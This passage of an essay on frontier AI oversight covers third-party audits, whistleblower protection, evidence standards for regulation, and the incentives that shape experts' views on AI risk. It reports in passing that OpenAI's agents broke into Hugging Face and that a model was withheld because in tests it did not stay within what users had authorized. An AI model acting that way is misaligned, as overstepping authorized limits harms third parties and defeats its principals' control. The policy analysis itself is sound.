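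| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | — | Selected models, records and staff | Mostly publication, with limits; OpenAI decides |
| White House accord | The company | Left open | Left open | Nothing binding |
| European Commission | The Commission | Public funds | What it demands about models on the EU market | Fines or restrictions |

Only the European Commission can investigate a developer without its consent, so on paper it comes closest to independent verification. But legal power isn't enough if the officials can't interpret what they receive. Brundage and colleagues think most governments will struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and they recommend private auditors under public supervision. METR's team at Anthropic has expertise and unusually good access, but it can't make the company change anything.

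Legislators have proposed ways to combine the two. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues reported that Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits of frontier developers. Two California bills introduced that year dealt with the auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defense against some lawsuits. That defense would have made a certificate very valuable, as financial rules once did for an AAA rating, and developers might have looked for the most lenient certifier. In November 2026 members of Congress were also discussing mandatory security audits of the most powerful models.

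### What an audit would have to include

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices, based on deep access to confidential information. In January 2026 they wrote that such audits did "not yet exist". They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best practice of 2025, with auditors relying heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at that level see more confidential material and examine the whole organization. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

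Their proposals address several of the failures in the older cases. They want standard contracts so that developers can't pick a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body with the power to discipline auditors. They note that Enron's auditor depended on a few large clients. An audit's conclusions should expire when the company changes its models, since a report can become misleading within weeks.

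Several of the authors would benefit if governments took their advice. The authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four groups that OpenAI chose in November. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them or buy their services. They mention that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own independence, including rules on pay and on when to withdraw from a case.

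Even an honest auditor with full access would have trouble judging AI risk. The Gujarat colleges could check a smoke measurement by repeating it, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that tests of an AI model are informative about its behavior in other settings. It is therefore easier for an auditor to verify that a company ran a test or reported an incident than that its next model will be safe.

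### Employees who report danger

Employees can sometimes reveal what an auditor would miss. But unlike physicians, the people who build frontier AI don't need a license, so no professional body can discipline them for staying silent about a danger or support them when they report one. AI also has no equivalent of the system that lets pilots report mistakes to NASA without fear of the regulator.

For years, some employees had reason to fear speaking out even after they left. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements promising never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. The company dropped the terms.

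Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who reports that an agent has broken into one company's server might not qualify, although a more general whistleblower law could protect her. The frontier law covers reports made to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients.

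By October 2026 OpenAI had fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to outside assessment. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Either way, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less from frightened employees.

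A company can also discourage unwelcome findings without firing anyone. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research on the harm AI might do, such as job losses, and that an economist had left over it. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous, and one of its executives told staff that the company should help solve such problems as well as publish research on them. That aim is reasonable for a business, but it means outsiders can't treat the published studies as a fair sample of the company's findings.

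Some knowledge never reaches a report. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that when engineers describe design dangers in emails, an opposing lawyer may later use those emails. A company that follows this advice will have fewer incriminating files, and its managers may know less about the risk.

### How much evidence to wait for

Developers' control of the data also matters to a dispute about when governments should act. In 2024 *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues replied the next year that such a standard can perpetuate ignorance, because the companies that know most about the risks have little reason to publish it.

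Their argument depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, for instance by banning a certain kind of model, while process rules limit how the developer does it, such as by requiring incident reports or outside risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once.

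A calculation with invented numbers shows how a reporting rule can be worthwhile when an immediate ban is not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of AI test is dangerous. Banning the test would cost $100 million and, if the danger is real, prevent $500 million in damage. The expected benefit of a ban is only $50 million, so the government should wait. A reporting rule would cost $1 million and reveal whether the danger is real in time to ban the test. Because there is a 10% chance that the rule leads to a ban worth $400 million after costs, its expected value is $40 million, or $39 million after subtracting its own cost. That benefit disappears if nobody reads the reports.

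Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States and Britain one each. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", but this probably underestimates the burden on small companies, which can't handle paperwork as easily as large ones.

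They also allege that five of the 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, did not disclose ties to industry. A note later added to the article acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know, but these ties don't make the argument wrong. Neither does the resemblance that Casper and colleagues find between recent calls for more evidence on AI and old statements about tobacco. Bendectin's maker also had a stake in denying a danger, and the evidence supported the denial.

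The two sides have since moved closer, or were never far apart. The 2024 article already supported incident reporting and outside testing, though it didn't specify what regulators should require. In 2025 Bommasani was a lead writer of California's report on frontier AI, which counts predictions and simulations as evidence alongside harms that have already happened. Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents, much as Casper and colleagues do. The two groups still disagree about how strong the evidence should be before a government restricts what developers can build.

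This partly repeats the debate about leaded gasoline. Kehoe's demand for proof of harm did so much damage because the industry paid for nearly all the research that could have provided that proof. Bommasani and colleagues want outsiders to collect evidence too, so their position is closer to the 1926 committee's, which allowed sales to continue but asked Congress to pay for further studies. Congress didn't fund them, and the committee's caution ended up having much the same effect as Kehoe's demand. If governments set a high standard of evidence for AI but left reporting and testing to voluntary promises, they would run the same risk.

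The case for restricting AI is weaker than the case for restricting lead was, because physicians in 1925 already knew that lead was a poison and were arguing about the dose, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. But lead levels in children's blood fell when the United States stopped adding lead to gasoline after fifty years, while people who lost control of a powerful AI system might not be able to correct their mistake.

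## What AI experts stand to gain or lose by their views on risk

Until outsiders can examine more of the developers' evidence, they have to rely partly on experts, and almost everyone who knows much about AI risk has a stake in how it is judged. The pump engineer lost sales whenever she admitted a risk, so she had an obvious incentive to understate it. Many AI experts have incentives to overstate risk as well as to understate it.

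| Who | What they could gain if people think the risk is small | What they could gain if people think it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' leaders, and staff who own shares | Sales, a higher share price, fewer rules | A reputation for powerful products; rules that hurt smaller rivals |
| Safety organizations | Good relations with the developers they study | Donations, recruits, influence |
| Donors to those organizations | A higher price for any AI shares they own | Proof that they gave wisely |
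| Academics | Jobs, grants and computing power from industry | Safety grants, press attention |
| Public skeptics | Standing; money for rival approaches to AI | Little |
| Investors | Higher share prices | Profits from firms that sell security or testing |
| Officials | Investment and growth to take credit for | Larger budgets and new powers |

The size of these stakes is rarely public. One exception is the stake of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI before he wrote *AI 2027*. The New York Times reported in 2024 that his OpenAI shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Founders and early investors have far more at stake.

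Some people belong in several rows. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has given heavily to AI safety groups and also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. People at both ends of the debate also have something at stake. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it practically zero. Yampolskiy has written a book arguing that AI can't be controlled, and LeCun has since started a company to develop an alternative to today's language models.

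### Whether developers gain from alarm

The simplest view is that AI developers gain by reassuring people about risk, as Ethyl and Merck did. Customers don't want a product that might attack their computers, and frightened voters ask for regulation.

Critics reply that talk of danger is good advertising, because a model that could threaten humanity must be very capable. In February 2019 OpenAI said it was withholding the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. The decision drew a lot of press coverage. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

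Alarm could also lead to rules that favor large companies. If a license cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on it, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

It is plausible that AI developers play down risk to protect sales, and also that they play it up as advertising. But a critic who holds both views can explain anything a developer says, so neither a calm statement nor a worried one is evidence that the critic is right. To be useful, the advertising theory has to predict something that could be false, for instance that developers' leaders began to warn of danger only once they had something to sell, or that they are calmer in private than in public.

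The timing is evidence against it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The evidence on private judgment is thin but also counts against it. In May 2015, Altman told Elon Musk in an email, later made public in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

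The email also suggests a more specific kind of motivated belief. Someone who wants to build powerful AI would find it most convenient to believe that it is very dangerous, that somebody will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if he builds it first. This belief justifies both warning about AI and racing to build it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described something similar at the company, telling *Scoop* that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead (Mills, 2026).

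Developers' lobbying is better evidence of whether they have more to gain from alarm or more to lose from regulation. In 2023 Altman publicly asked for regulation, while Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety duties on models that cost more than $100 million to train, which spared most startups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, which is a respectable position. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Still, when a rule would have fallen mainly on the largest developers, most of them behaved as though they had more to lose from regulation than to gain from alarm.

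### Whether safety groups depend on alarm

Safety organizations more clearly stand to gain from the view that AI risk is high. A group that exists to prevent AI disasters would have trouble raising money if it announced that the danger was small. This incentive can shape a group's views without anyone lying, because donors support people who are already worried, and those people hire others like themselves. Brokerage houses promoted sincere optimists in much the same way.

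Many of the researchers could earn far more at a developer, so money is a poor explanation for why they chose the work. It better explains why an organization might be slow to notice that it was wrong. Some safety-funded research also reaches conclusions that don't support alarm. Open Philanthropy, a major donor to AI safety, helped fund the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel expected much slower progress than the leaders of frontier developers did.

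Those leaders predicted AI at or above human level between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave only a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid" scenario, the one closest to some of the leaders' claims. The people with the most to gain from fast progress predicted the fastest progress, as one would expect if their stake had biased them. But they had also seen unreleased models, and experts outside the companies have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

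### Industry and academia in surveys

If stakes strongly affected beliefs about risk, people who work in industry should give different answers from academics. Surveys have mostly found little difference.

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, but they asked about AI's progress and effects on society rather than catastrophe.

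A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named a threat to human existence, and that the share was similar in industry and academia. This is consistent with the median of 5%, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which is already here.

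Field did find differences. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

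The averages for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of seven people, and those for industry with a group of 14. With so few people, the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia on the first statement could easily be chance. On the other two statements, industry staff were slightly less complacent than academics. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to dismiss as chance.

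These surveys are weak evidence about frontier developers. "Industry" includes people who use AI to read X-rays or recommend films and own no shares in OpenAI. The overall response rate to Grace and colleagues' survey was 15%, and industry researchers were only 61% as likely to reply as researchers in general, so about 9% of them answered. Frontier developers were also worth much less in 2023 than they are now.

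### People choose their jobs

Stakes may affect experts' risk estimates even if academics and employees of AI developers give the same answers, because people who are worried about AI may seek jobs at developers to make it safer. Suppose academics put the risk at 5% on average. Suppose also that people who join a developer would have put it at 8% on average, but owning its shares lowers each person's estimate by 3 points. A survey would then find an average of 5% in both groups.

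Self-selection can produce very large differences even when no job is involved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The wording was slightly different and AI had improved in the meantime, but the main reason is probably that worried people are more likely to attend such an event. A career in AI safety can certainly attract an unusually worried group too, so the safety researchers' answers in Field's survey may have little to do with their salaries.

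Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may have made researchers more worried, or those who were already worried may have spent more time thinking about it.

People who worry less about AI also opt out of surveys about its risks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If many skeptics did the same, the survey's median risk estimate is too high.

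A better test would follow the same people as their stakes changed, for example by asking for their estimates of risk before they joined an AI developer, after they received shares and after they sold them. Surveys like this are hard to find, so there is no good estimate of how much owning shares in a developer affects what its staff believe about risk.

### Words that cost little

Another approach is to look at what people have given up for their stated beliefs. An act is good evidence of sincerity if someone who didn't hold the belief would have lost much more by it, or if it brought no other benefit.

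By this standard, the best-known letter of 2026 is weak evidence. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a "real risk" that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

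Most signatories risked little by signing. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it agreed with the idea and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment, so its employees had less protection. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It came a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, when discussing a proposal for the whole industry was more comfortable than answering questions about one company. Developers already in the lead could also benefit from a coordinated slowdown, since it would spare them an expensive race.

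In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi concludes that many employees are terrified. But he praises the letter for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger, which makes a signature poor evidence of terror. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions a Google employee who signed although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed; if 20,000 could have, about 6% did.

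The letter shows that worry about the pace of AI is respectable among the leaders of these companies, which an outsider could have doubted. But the letter should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

### Decisions that companies paid for, or avoided paying for

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change somewhat weakened Anthropic's reputation for caution, but it removed the chance of a very expensive delay. It also benefited Anthropic's investors and gave other developers an excuse to promise less.

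The change is evidence that companies may not keep voluntary promises when doing so would hurt their business, so outsiders should give less weight to similar promises, from Anthropic or anyone else. It doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped believing in the danger. A company that was sure of the danger but expected its rivals to carry on regardless could have made the same change, and so could one that had never believed in it.

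OpenAI gave up more in September, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what users had authorized. OpenAI lost or postponed sales, though nobody outside the company knows how much they were worth, and its competitors gained time.

A maker's decision to withhold its own product is usually good evidence of a defect, because the maker is acting against its own commercial interest. A maker's warning should count for more than a remedy seller's for the same reason. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution. Its agents had already broken into another company, a senator was investigating, and a second such accident with a product it had released knowing the risk would have been ruinous in court. An outsider can still be fairly confident that OpenAI found a serious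 fault in this model. The decision is much weaker evidence that OpenAI expects a catastrophe, especially since it kept selling its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Resignations

According to Mills, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, since he would have had to stay for six to keep any. He didn't say what they would have been worth. His resignation post accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly, even though he still owned OpenAI shares and would profit from its success.

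He also gained publicity, with more than 115 million views of his post, and a researcher with experience at two leading developers can easily find other work. Safety organizations benefited too. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days.

Coxon said the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* quotes his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, executives do the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts, which is that they would sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is one man's account of other people's conversations, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that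 important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view.

Kokotajlo's case is similar. In 2024, he refused to agree to OpenAI's ban on criticism by departing staff, although he expected to lose his $1.7 million in shares as a result. OpenAI later dropped the ban.

Both men almost certainly meant what they said, but as with LeMessurier and his tower, that doesn't mean they were right. Developers employ thousands of people, and a few of them would probably be frightened enough to resign even if the danger were small. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is severe. She thinks at least one resignation like Coxon's is 95% likely if it is severe and 80% likely if it isn't. Hearing of one should raise her estimate only to about 12%. A hundred such resignations from one company would be much stronger evidence, because they would be very unlikely if its staff saw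 little to fear.

People who think AI is safe have fewer ways to prove that they mean it. An unworried engineer stays in his job and keeps his shares, but so might a worried one who needs the money. A developer could back up its reassurances by accepting unlimited liability for damage its models do, since it would expect to pay little only if it expected little damage. But this would be weak evidence of its views on disasters that cost more than the company is worth, because it couldn't pay for them in full.
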